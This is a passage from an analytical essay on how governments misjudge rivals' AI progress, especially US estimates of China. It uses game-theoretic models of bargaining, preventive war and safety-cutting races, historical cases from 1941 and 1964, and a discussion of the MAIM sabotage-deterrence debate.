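| 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% |

An agency that lowers its warning threshold from 1 to 0 after an embarrassing surprise will miss far fewer breakthroughs, but it will raise three times as many false alarms. To reduce both errors, it needs evidence that better distinguishes when a breakthrough has occurred from when it hasn't.

This mechanism predicts that, after R1, American agencies will overestimate China until a damaging false alarm leads them to underestimate it. Public commentary fits the first half of that prediction. For the agencies it is only an inference, because there is no public record of anyone being punished for missing DeepSeek or of any office changing its threshold.

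However, agencies may not be blamed equally for both kinds of error. Tetlock and Mellers observe that people usually treat failing to predict a disaster as worse than predicting one that never comes. Overestimates of a rival's AI are also less likely to come to light. If agencies are blamed more often for underestimates, their threshold will more often be too low than too high, and on average they will overestimate the rival.

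### A steady lean or large swings?

Few studies directly examine how officials judge Chinese AI, and no public study seems to have checked their estimates against later measurements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts about AI. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, some complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials". Such ignorance would make errors larger without pushing them in one direction.

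*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says there is evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese progress. That may be true of earlier years, but the release of R1, six months before the paper came out, showed that many Americans had been underestimating it. Intelligence agencies may not know whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts.

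Psychology gives more reason to expect estimates of a rival's AI capabilities to swing between too low and too high than to stay wrong in one direction. Analysts who rely on chip counts and old estimates can underrate a fast-improving developer until it releases something too striking to explain away. Leaders then react to the vivid event, analysts try not to be surprised again, and the estimates go too high. Being blamed more for underestimates than for overestimates may also push analysts somewhat towards overestimating, but nobody has measured how much.

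Jervis thinks governments generally see other states as more hostile than they are, partly because officials think it is safer to be too suspicious than too trusting. Americans who assume Chinese policy reflects ambitions like their own would err in the same direction. Estimates of how hard China is racing are therefore more likely to be consistently too high than estimates of how good its models are.

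Estimates may swing less among people who commit to a number. Jervis advises decision-makers to work out before an event what evidence would count against their beliefs, so that they notice when they should be surprised. In one small example, the three people who guessed Kimi K3's score in advance probably overestimated the model by less than the commentators who declared America's lead gone.

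## Mathematical models of misjudged rivals

A wrong estimate does harm by changing what a government does. Game theorists study this with small mathematical models in which each side chooses the best action given what it believes. Which error is worse depends on the model. In a single negotiation, a government that underestimates its rival can end up at war. If the rival is growing stronger, a government that overestimates the growth may attack for no good reason. In a race to build a dangerous technology, even accurate information about the rival can raise the risk.

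### Bargaining over a fixed prize

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments fight when war brings losses to both sides. If two governments knew how a war would end, they could agree on a similar division beforehand and avoid those losses.

Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. Each side would also lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. A can therefore expect p − 0.1 from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − 0.1. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1.

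A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Let the true p be 0.5. B knows this, but A may not.

| A's estimate of p | A demands | B's response | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.6 | Accepts | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 (underestimates B) | 0.8 | Fights | 0.4 on average | 0.4 on average |
| 0.3 (overestimates B) | 0.4 | Accepts | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A loses 0.2 from either error. When A overestimates B, B gains the 0.2, but when A underestimates B, the war destroys it. When the error is smaller, underestimating B is worse for A than overestimating it. If A overestimates B by 0.05, it loses only 0.05, but if it underestimates B by the same amount, there is still a war and A loses the full 0.2.

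If A knows that its estimate is rough, it has to weigh a better deal against the risk of war. Suppose A knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. If A raises its demand slightly, it gains slightly when B still accepts but loses 0.2 when the increase makes B fight. A's best demand is 0.6, and B then fights half the time. For a range of this kind, the chance of war is 1 minus the total cost of war divided by the width of the range (here 1 − 0.2/0.4). If A could narrow the range to 0.2 or less, there would be no war. Even unbiased estimates can therefore cause wars if they are uncertain enough.

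B can be wrong too. With these costs, no deal satisfies both sides if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2. Fearon gives the example of 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty.

Fearon assumes that leaders are rational but doubts that they always are when judging military strength. If they were, a leader who saw a rival refuse to back down should sometimes conclude that the rival was stronger than expected. Fearon knows of no clear case of this in any international crisis, though leaders often change their minds about how willing a rival is to fight. The lack of clear cases fits the psychological evidence that people hold on to earlier estimates.

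### When the rival is growing stronger

The example above ends after one bargain. Fearon also considers states that divide a prize worth 1 every year, with each year's prize worth δ times as much as the one before. Let p₁ be the rival's chance of winning a war this year, p₂ its chance in every later year, and c the home side's cost of war. The home side does best to attack now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

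The most the rival can offer for peace is the whole of this year's prize. From next year it will be stronger and will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ) every year, the most the home side would accept rather than fight. The inequality holds when the home side values the whole prize now, followed by those terms, less than a war now. The rival would willingly promise to demand less later, but nobody can enforce the promise.

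Suppose δ is 0.9, so the stream of prizes is worth 10. Suppose also that c is 1, a tenth of that. The right-hand side is then 0.01. If the rival's chance is 0.5 now, the home side should attack if it expects that chance to exceed about 0.57 next year.

| What the home side believes | p₁ | p₂ | δp₂ − p₁ | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.005 | No |
| Rival too strong in both years | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.015 | No |
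| Rival too weak in both years | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.005 | No |
| Rival too weak now, too strong later | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Yes |

In this example, a government that overestimates its rival by the same amount in both years has no reason to attack. It attacks when it overestimates the rival's growth, which can happen partly because it underestimates the rival's present strength. This is worrying for AI because rates of progress are harder to estimate than levels. An official who judges China's present AI by its chips, and its future AI by fear of a hidden breakthrough, could make both errors in the last row.

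In this model the home side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not because it expects the rival to attack later. The two governments may fight even if they agree completely about who is stronger. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem of unenforceable promises, more than secrecy, creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. One solution Fearon mentions is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength.

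### A threshold for preventive attack

A simpler rule captures much of this. Let q be the probability the home side gives to the rival winning a decisive advantage if left alone, L the loss if that happens, and K the cost of preventing it by sabotage or attack. Waiting costs qL on average and attacking costs K, so the home side should attack if qL > K, or

q > K/L

If K is 2 and L is 10, the threshold is 20%. Suppose the true probability is 10% but officials believe it is 30%. They attack, for a loss of 2, when the expected loss from waiting was 1. If the true probability is 30% but they believe it is 10%, they wait, for an expected loss of 3, when the loss from attacking was 2. Each error adds 1 to the expected loss, but the overestimate makes war certain, while the underestimate leaves a 30% chance of defeat.

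The rule assumes that an attack always works. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 40%. The rule is also very sensitive to L. For an official who thinks losing the race would be a thousand times worse than a war, the threshold for attacking is 0.1%, and nobody can estimate a rival's chances that precisely.

The home side can also wait and look again. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state, the observer, that sees a rival's nuclear weapons programme imperfectly. Unless the two make a deal, the observer holds off attacking until the weapon seems imminent. The programme advances at random times, and the observer finds out at random times. The rival may therefore get the weapon by surprise, or the observer may attack a programme that was not close to success. Once the rival has the weapon, there is no war in the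 model, because the observer offers better terms and the rival accepts them. L is then the value of those concessions.

Waiting can be better than attacking at once even when the rival programme is likely to succeed. In an invented example, suppose K is still 2, L is still 10, and the programme has a 60% chance of eventual success, far above the 20% threshold. In a year the home side will know whether the programme is going to succeed. If there is a 5% chance that the rival finishes before then, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5 from surprise plus 1.1 from attacking later in the 55% of cases where the programme would succeed after that year. The total of 1.6 is less than the loss of 2 from attacking now. The two options are equal when the chance of an early finish is 10%, and at 15% the expected loss from waiting rises to 2.4, so the home side should attack at once.

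So officials who are right that a rival will probably succeed can still start an unnecessary war if they overestimate how fast it will get there. Waiting is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons because a developer can finish a new model in months and keep it internal for weeks more, so a rival's capabilities can change a lot between two estimates.

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) finds, in an earlier model, that when one side already has a new military technology, war is more likely if the other side's acquisition of it is likely and would cause a large, durable shift in power. An AI lead might be durable if it let its owner speed up its own research, but would not be if others could copy it within six months.

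### Secret programmes and mistaken wars

The models so far take the rival's programme as given. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) lets the rival decide whether to start one, knowing that the other side is watching. A weaker state can arm in secret at a cost k. If the programme succeeds, the weaker state's position improves by M, at the stronger state's expense. The stronger state detects a programme with probability d and never gets a false alarm. It can then offer terms or fight a preventive war, which destroys value C.

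If M is less than k, arming isn't worth the expense. If M is less than C, the stronger state tolerates it. If M exceeds both, the outcome depends on detection. When detection is good enough that (1 − d)M is no more than k, the weaker state expects to be caught and does not arm, so there is no war.

If detection is worse than that, both states randomize in equilibrium, because the weaker state would have no reason to arm if the stronger state always attacked after seeing nothing, and would always arm if it never did. The weaker state arms with probability 1/(d + (1 − d)M/C), and the stronger state, having seen nothing, keeps the peace with probability k/((1 − d)M). The stronger state's belief that the other is arming, after it has seen nothing, then equals C/M. This is the K/L threshold again, but here the rival's choices bring the belief to the threshold.

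The figures below apply these formulas with M = 0.4, C = 0.2 and k = 0.1.

| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance the weaker state arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against a state that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | None |

Better intelligence makes mistaken wars much rarer, but at first it barely reduces the total number of wars. The weaker state arms more often, because the stronger state is less willing to attack on suspicion alone. At 75%, arming and war both disappear. Real governments should not expect such a sharp drop, since it depends on both sides knowing d and all the costs exactly. The assumption of no false alarms is also optimistic, as the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes showed.

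The mistaken wars in the table occur without bias. When the stronger state detects nothing, it believes there is a 50% chance of a programme, and a programme does exist in half of those cases. Bias would change the outcome. With a 50% chance of detection, a state so suspicious that it always attacked would leave its rival no reason to arm, so every war would be a mistake. A state so trusting that it attacked only on proof would face a rival that always armed. It would detect the programme and fight half the time, and be taken by surprise the rest of the time.

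An attack may also only delay a rival. In a longer version of Debs and Monteiro's model, a preventive war stops the weaker state from arming for N periods. With δ at 0.9, an attack that prevents arming for ten periods is worthwhile if M is more than about 15% of C. If it prevents arming for only one period, M must be more than 53% of C. The case for sabotaging a data centre is likewise weaker if it would delay a rival's AI by only a few months.

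### Races in which safety costs speed

Unlike these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes accidents but not war. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team is just as happy for another team to win safely as to do so itself, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

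Suppose there are two teams, e is 1 and both know that the leader is ahead by 0.3. The trailing team has nothing to lose, so it will give up all its safety if that lets it win. The leader can stay in front only by keeping its own safety no higher than 0.3, which means at least a 70% risk of disaster. In general, the leader can stay in front with a safety level of up to the gap divided by e. If e is still 1, a gap of 0.1 means a risk of at least 90%, and a gap of 1 or more lets the leader be completely safe.

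If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. The risks below follow from the model with two teams and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Average risk if μ = 1 | Average risk if μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

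If a team doesn't know where it stands, cutting safety a little only slightly improves its chance of winning and makes its AI more dangerous if it wins. A team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much safety it has to give up to get ahead. As the table shows, risk is also lower when μ is higher, because skill then matters more than risk-taking. More teams make the race more dangerous. With four teams that know nothing and μ at 2, the risk is 50% instead of zero.

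Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply similar ideas to states building a dangerous military technology. Their states also trade safety for performance and may know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. But a small lead need not guarantee victory. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more.

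Suppose two equally capable states each win with probability σ(kx), where x is a state's lead in performance, k is the decisiveness of the race and σ is the S-shaped curve from CAISI's scoring formula. Let s be a state's level of safety, and assume that losing is as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises the state's chance of winning by kε/4, which adds skε/4 to its expected payoff. It also makes a victory less safe, which subtracts ε/2 because the state wins half the time. These effects balance when s = 2/k, so safety is 0.5 if k is 4, but only 0.2 if k is 10.

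Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, and race harder when they discover that they are close. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ at 1, two teams that know neither team's capability face a 50% risk. If they then learn both capabilities, the risk falls when the gap is above 0.5, which has a 25% chance of happening, and rises otherwise. The average risk goes up to 67%.

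Wrong information can be even worse. Suppose the true gap is 0.5. A leader that knew this would choose a safety level of 0.5. A leader that overestimates its rival and believes the gap is 0.2 will choose 0.2, needlessly raising the risk from 50% to 80%. A leader that underestimates its rival and believes the gap is 0.8 will choose 0.8 and lose. If the rival notices the mistake, it can win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a risk of just over 70%. If it doesn't notice but has already given up all its safety in desperation, it wins and disaster is certain.

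In that last case, the outcome depends on what the rival knows about the leader's beliefs. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about what an opponent believes from uncertainty about its aims or capabilities and from poor observation of its actions, and analyses how each can lead to conflict. Outsiders know little about how Beijing judges American AI, and so even less about how Beijing thinks Washington judges China's.

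According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up, provided it is not very capable or is only moderately hostile to the leader. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the lagging state gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. Two governments that misjudge the gap could therefore miss a deal that would have suited both.

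### Why rivals do not simply disclose

In the bargaining example, B could prevent the war by telling A that p is 0.5. But B gets 0.6 instead of 0.4 if A believes p is 0.3, so a weak B would also claim to be strong, and A has no reason to believe the claim even when it is true. Fearon proves that if announcements do not directly affect payoffs, then in any equilibrium where A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

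Actions are more convincing if a weak or unwilling state would not take them. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. Some of these make war more likely.

A developer that releases an AI model can't fake a high score on a private test that someone else runs, but it can easily hold back its best model. A rival government can therefore use releases to prove that its country's developers have reached a certain level, though outsiders still won't know how much more those developers can do. Exaggerating strength helps in a negotiation, but it invites an attack if it pushes the other side's q above K/L. A state that is weak now and expects to be strong soon has good reason to hide its progress until an attack would come too late.

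Some capabilities stop working once the other side knows about them. In 1904, for example, Japan could not have explained how it planned to beat Russia without making the plan less likely to succeed. Green and Long study this trade-off in long peacetime competitions in *Conceal or Reveal?*. A state that reveals a secret capability may gain political influence, but the rival may then find a way to counter it. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability that can be duplicated, presumably because losing one copy then matters less. States are also more likely to reveal a capability that the rival may not be able to counter.

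For AI, this suggests that a government would hide a cyberattack that relies on a single software flaw, because the rival could fix the flaw in a day. The government could more safely reveal a model that finds new flaws faster than the rival can fix them. It could also disclose only part of what it knows, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they announced their cryptography findings but withheld the methods.

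Even a partial disclosure can help a rival catch up. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that revealed technology will spread. This risk is probably high for AI, given how quickly reasoning models spread after OpenAI's o1.

In the race models, safety, as well as advantage, can be a reason for states to stay silent about their progress. Two states that are nearly level become less careful if they learn how close they are. A state with a large lead makes everyone safer by proving it, but if states disclosed only large leads, their rivals would soon take silence as a sign of a small lead.

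### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

Underestimates cause war in the one-off bargain because A's only choice is how much to demand. If the rival will grow later, A can also attack to prevent that growth, so overestimating the growth is dangerous. These results are compatible because the first concerns the rival's present strength and the second its growth. A government could demand too much today because it thinks the rival is weak, then attack next month to stop it from becoming as strong as the government expects.

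The models seem to contradict each other more directly about transparency, but they differ in what rivals learn about each other. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro find that transparency brings peace, because the stronger state can see what its rival is doing and punish it, so the rival behaves. Armstrong and colleagues find in *Racing to the Precipice* that transparency raises the risk of disaster, but the teams in their model see only how capable the others are and can't punish anyone for cutting safety. If each team could see the others' safety levels and punish low ones, transparency might well reduce the risk. An agreement that let inspectors check safety procedures without revealing how capable the AI systems were would avoid much of the conflict between the two results.

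Most of these models also assume that beliefs are right on average, so they predict the effects of uncertainty better than the effects of a systematic bias, such as a lasting belief that China is set on racing. Modellers can add a bias by hand, as in the examples above, but the mathematics does not show how likely that bias is.

Nobody has measured K, L, e or μ for AI. If K is 2, an official who estimates L at 10 should attack when the probability exceeds 20%. That threshold falls to 7% if the estimate of L is three times higher and rises to 60% if it is three times lower. Officials could therefore agree on every fact about the rival's chips and models and still disagree about whether to attack.

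## Whether overestimating or underestimating a rival is more dangerous

A wrong estimate of a rival's AI can contribute to a war, to a race in which developers neglect safety, or to a loss of leverage. A government loses leverage when it concedes something it could have kept, or when it becomes too weak to resist its rival's demands. A safety researcher who fears a rushed AI system and a trade negotiator who fears a bad deal may agree on all the facts but disagree about whether overestimating or underestimating a rival is worse.

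### The case against overestimating

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes competition over superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, as a trust dilemma. In its account, both states would rather hold back together, and each races only if it believes the other will.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing against a restrained rival is worth 3, racing against a racing rival is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. A state should then race if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race. If the true chance is 20% but officials believe it is 60%, they will start a race that neither side wanted. The rival will notice and race too, and the officials will think their estimate was right. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could similarly push China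 into one.

But estimates are only one cause of racing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage writes that he thinks commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Washington's behaviour has not always matched its rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government consistently bent on racing would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. A government that badly overestimates its rival may also give up because it thinks it has already lost.

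The next claim is that racing weakens safety work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued instead that the United States should race hard now to build a lead it can later use for safety work.

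But a government can use only as much of its lead as it knows about. If America is seven months ahead and officials think it is two, they will allow at most two months for extra safety work. Officials also have to be willing to use the lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would be.

The last claim is that fear of a rival's breakthrough leads to preventive attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so they might attack to prevent an advantage that the technology could never provide. Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI would let any state destroy a nuclear-armed opponent's forces in a single attack. The opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker could not rehearse under real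 conditions.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that nuclear powers would fight over what looks like harmless research, and expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They still think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Underestimating a rival may even help prevent war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project, or believe they can still win. A rival that underestimates the leader could easily believe it can still win. On this argument, the danger comes when the rival realises how far behind it is.

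### The case against underestimating

A government that underestimates its rival may demand too much, and in the simple bargaining model this error causes a war. War seems less likely to result when both sides have nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent. A misjudged demand about chips or export rules would more probably lose the government leverage. For example, when Washington misjudged Beijing's readiness to refuse H200s, the mistake upset US export plans but brought no threat of war.

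An overly bold demand is more dangerous if it concerns Taiwan, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

Underestimating a rival can also make a government complacent. Officials who believe they are a year ahead may put off securing AI laboratories against spies, or preparing banks and power companies for cyberattacks. If the rival is only two months behind, the officials will run out of time. But they also have less reason to rush their own developers. A complacent government can therefore lose leverage while making the race safer for everyone else, at least until it discovers its mistake.

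That discovery is the third danger, because frightened officials may rush into steps they would have rejected with more thought, such as cancelling safety tests or approving sabotage. Declarations that America's lead was gone appeared within days of Kimi K3's release, which shows how fast opinion can change, although no government decision of that kind followed.

### Does sudden revision matter more?

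Some would say that how quickly a government corrects its estimate matters more than whether it first overestimated or underestimated its rival. If its estimate of China's lag falls from eight months to four over a year, it has time to strengthen its defences and talk to Beijing, but if the same drop happens in a day, officials have to act before they know whether the new figure is right.

In a related argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps says the main danger is a long period before artificial general intelligence in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race could shorten this period and give both sides similar expectations. Brundage objects that speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry skip precautions. They are partly discussing different outcomes. Kreps's remedy might make war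 through miscalculation less likely, but it accepts the racing that Brundage fears.

When an estimate changes suddenly, the direction of the change still matters. US officials did not panic in 1961 when they learned that the missile gap did not exist. Governments become alarmed when they learn that a rival is stronger than they believed, and if the rival has not actually changed, the earlier estimate was too low. Much of the danger of sudden revisions therefore comes from having underestimated the rival. The exception is a real breakthrough, which can make a correct estimate badly wrong within days.

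### Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, expecting to win before winter. Its planners had expected to face about 200 Soviet divisions. On 11 August Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary that they had already counted 360. German intelligence had also estimated that the Soviets had about 10,000 tanks, less than half the true figure. The Germans knew that Stalin had purged his officers and that the Red Army had fought badly against Finland, and Nazi racial beliefs made them more inclined to expect a collapse.

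This is probably the best historical case for the view that underestimating a rival causes war, but Hitler already wanted this war. He wanted land in the east, and he expected the Soviet Union to become more dangerous with time. Low estimates of Soviet strength made the war look easier to win.

Hitler gave conflicting accounts of whether better intelligence would have stopped him from invading the Soviet Union. General Heinz Guderian, who had published a high estimate of Soviet tank numbers before the war, recalled Hitler saying in August 1941 that he would not have started the war if he had believed that estimate. In June 1942, a Finnish sound engineer secretly recorded Hitler telling Finland's commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that he would have attacked anyway because he had no alternative.

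Stalin misjudged Germany too. He dismissed repeated warnings of the invasion, partly because he doubted that Germany would open a second front while still fighting Britain. He misread Germany's intentions more than its strength, and his mistake left Soviet armies badly unprepared. Both governments' errors contributed to the harm each side suffered in the war, which killed about 27 million Soviet citizens and ended with the destruction of the German state.

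Neither country had nuclear weapons. A government that underestimates its rival's AI today will still know how many nuclear missiles the rival has, and so is much less likely to expect an easy victory. The closest modern equivalent may be a cyberattack. Officials who wrongly think a rival cannot defend its networks or strike back may approve an operation they would otherwise reject.

### China's nuclear test in 1964

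American officials watched China's nuclear programme for years before its first test. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Meanwhile, American military planners considered options including sabotage, a blockade and air strikes.

By the summer of 1964, satellite photographs had shown a test site at Lop Nor in western China. On 26 August, intelligence analysts estimated that the site could be ready in about two months, but that China would probably not have enough nuclear material for a test until after the end of the year. They expected a plutonium bomb and did not realise how much enriched uranium China had. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October, at least two and a half months earlier than they had thought likely.

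President Johnson and his senior advisers had already agreed on 15 September that they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack. They would reconsider if fighting with China broke out for other reasons, and they were willing to explore joint action with Moscow.

A State Department study had argued that a Chinese nuclear bomb would not greatly change the balance of power, because the American arsenal was so much larger and China would probably be cautious. Air strikes might miss undiscovered sites, and even a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps only four or five years.

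These officials' error about the date made little difference to their decision. They put the chance of a Chinese bomb close to 100%, but held back because they thought the losses from an attack, K, would be large compared with the losses from a Chinese bomb, L, which made the threshold for preventive attack, K/L, high. If they had thought the bomb would let China dominate the United States, the same photographs would have supported an air strike.

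The case also somewhat supports the view that surprise does harm. On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might soon carry out a test. The public had 17 days to get used to the idea, and the response was calmer than in 1949, when the Soviet test caught Washington unprepared. Early warning was probably not the only reason, because China was also a much weaker rival than the Soviet Union.

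### A threat to sabotage superintelligence projects

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, put L much higher for AI than Johnson's advisers did for the Chinese bomb. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so they think its rivals would sabotage the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

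Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. The threat is that a state that saw a rival starting this would begin with mild interference and become more aggressive if the rival continued. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes possible steps, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that fear of a rival losing control of its AI could also motivate sabotage.

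Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They consider the threat credible because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, most AI laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt chip supplies for months or years.

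Such a threat deters a rival only if the rival is more likely to suffer sabotage when it bids for dominance than when it does not. In the earlier invented example, analysts with a high alarm threshold detect 50% of hidden breakthroughs and raise a false alarm in 16% of other cases. With a low threshold, the figures are 84% and 50%. The difference is 34 percentage points in both cases. If every alarm led to sabotage, a state that switched to the low threshold would attack many more harmless projects without giving its rival any more reason to hold back. It would need better evidence to deter its rival more effectively.

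### Could rivals see enough?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states could not reliably judge a rival's progress, because they would watch chips and data centres, which can be poor guides to it. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and order sabotage. They might also miss a powerful new model design. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both the criticism and the reply.

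A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report it, and they would have to watch many separate laboratories. Espionage could itself cause a crisis, since the methods that reveal a rival's progress also let a state steal its work. The rival would have good reason to spread false information that made it look weaker. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions the assumption that great powers will recognise when a rival is approaching superintelligence.

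According to AI Frontiers, doubts about a rival's progress could produce a spiral. A state that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence can wait for better information or attack. If it also expects the rival to attack on suspicion, it has a reason to attack first. Both governments could reason this way even if neither was close.

According to AI Frontiers, China can spy on American laboratories more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, so China would be better informed about its rival. This may be slightly reassuring, because China is behind and so has more reason to attack.

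Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly blame their proposal for the danger of poor visibility, which exists in any race to superintelligence. They argue that without agreed limits, frightened states would attack anyway, with less warning. In most projections they know of, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. States could also check the location of chips and let AI systems help inspect data centres.

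They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has yet taken the grid down.

The reply's first point is good, because abandoning the proposal would not make Chinese laboratories easier to observe. Gradual escalation would also reduce the harm from a false alarm if the victim recognised the attack as limited, since a mistaken cyberattack is less destructive than a mistaken missile strike. The reply is weaker on verification. Inspections would fix much of the problem, but they require cooperation, which is least likely when both sides are preparing sabotage. A government that expects sabotage also has more reason to hide its projects.

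Inspectors would also need to distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from civilian AI work, which Katzke and Futerman think would be easy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think military and civilian AI are so closely mixed that monitoring would expose a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe are probably closer to the truth, because the companies most likely to automate AI research also serve millions of customers.

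Other critics doubt the threat of sabotage itself. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or suffers sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined state towards slower, less risky methods. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart.

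### What players did in simulation games

No government has faced an imminent superintelligence, so researchers have used role-playing games to explore how a government might act. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, which represented about two years, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort without knowing the others' choices. Teams could keep their policy actions or their research secret. A facilitator decided the results, often by rolling dice.

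In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI. Players very often stole models and research secrets, and a theft on the last turn could immediately change the balance of power. Secret cyber forces seemed to destabilise games more than conventional forces, perhaps because everyone could see conventional forces growing. In about a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of competition for chips.

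Players also raced. Companies talked to governments about safety but often neglected it internally. Facilitators explicitly offered almost every team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay over safety concerns, and none took it. The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly often failed because someone secretly broke them.

These results suggest that accurate information can be dangerous. In the paper's example of an attack by the side that was behind, China and the Chinese company Tencent launch a cyberattack to stop Google's parent company, Alphabet, after correctly learning that it is pursuing the most advanced AI. Better intelligence would not have prevented the attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put more hope in an agreement, made well in advance, that the winner will respect the others' independence.

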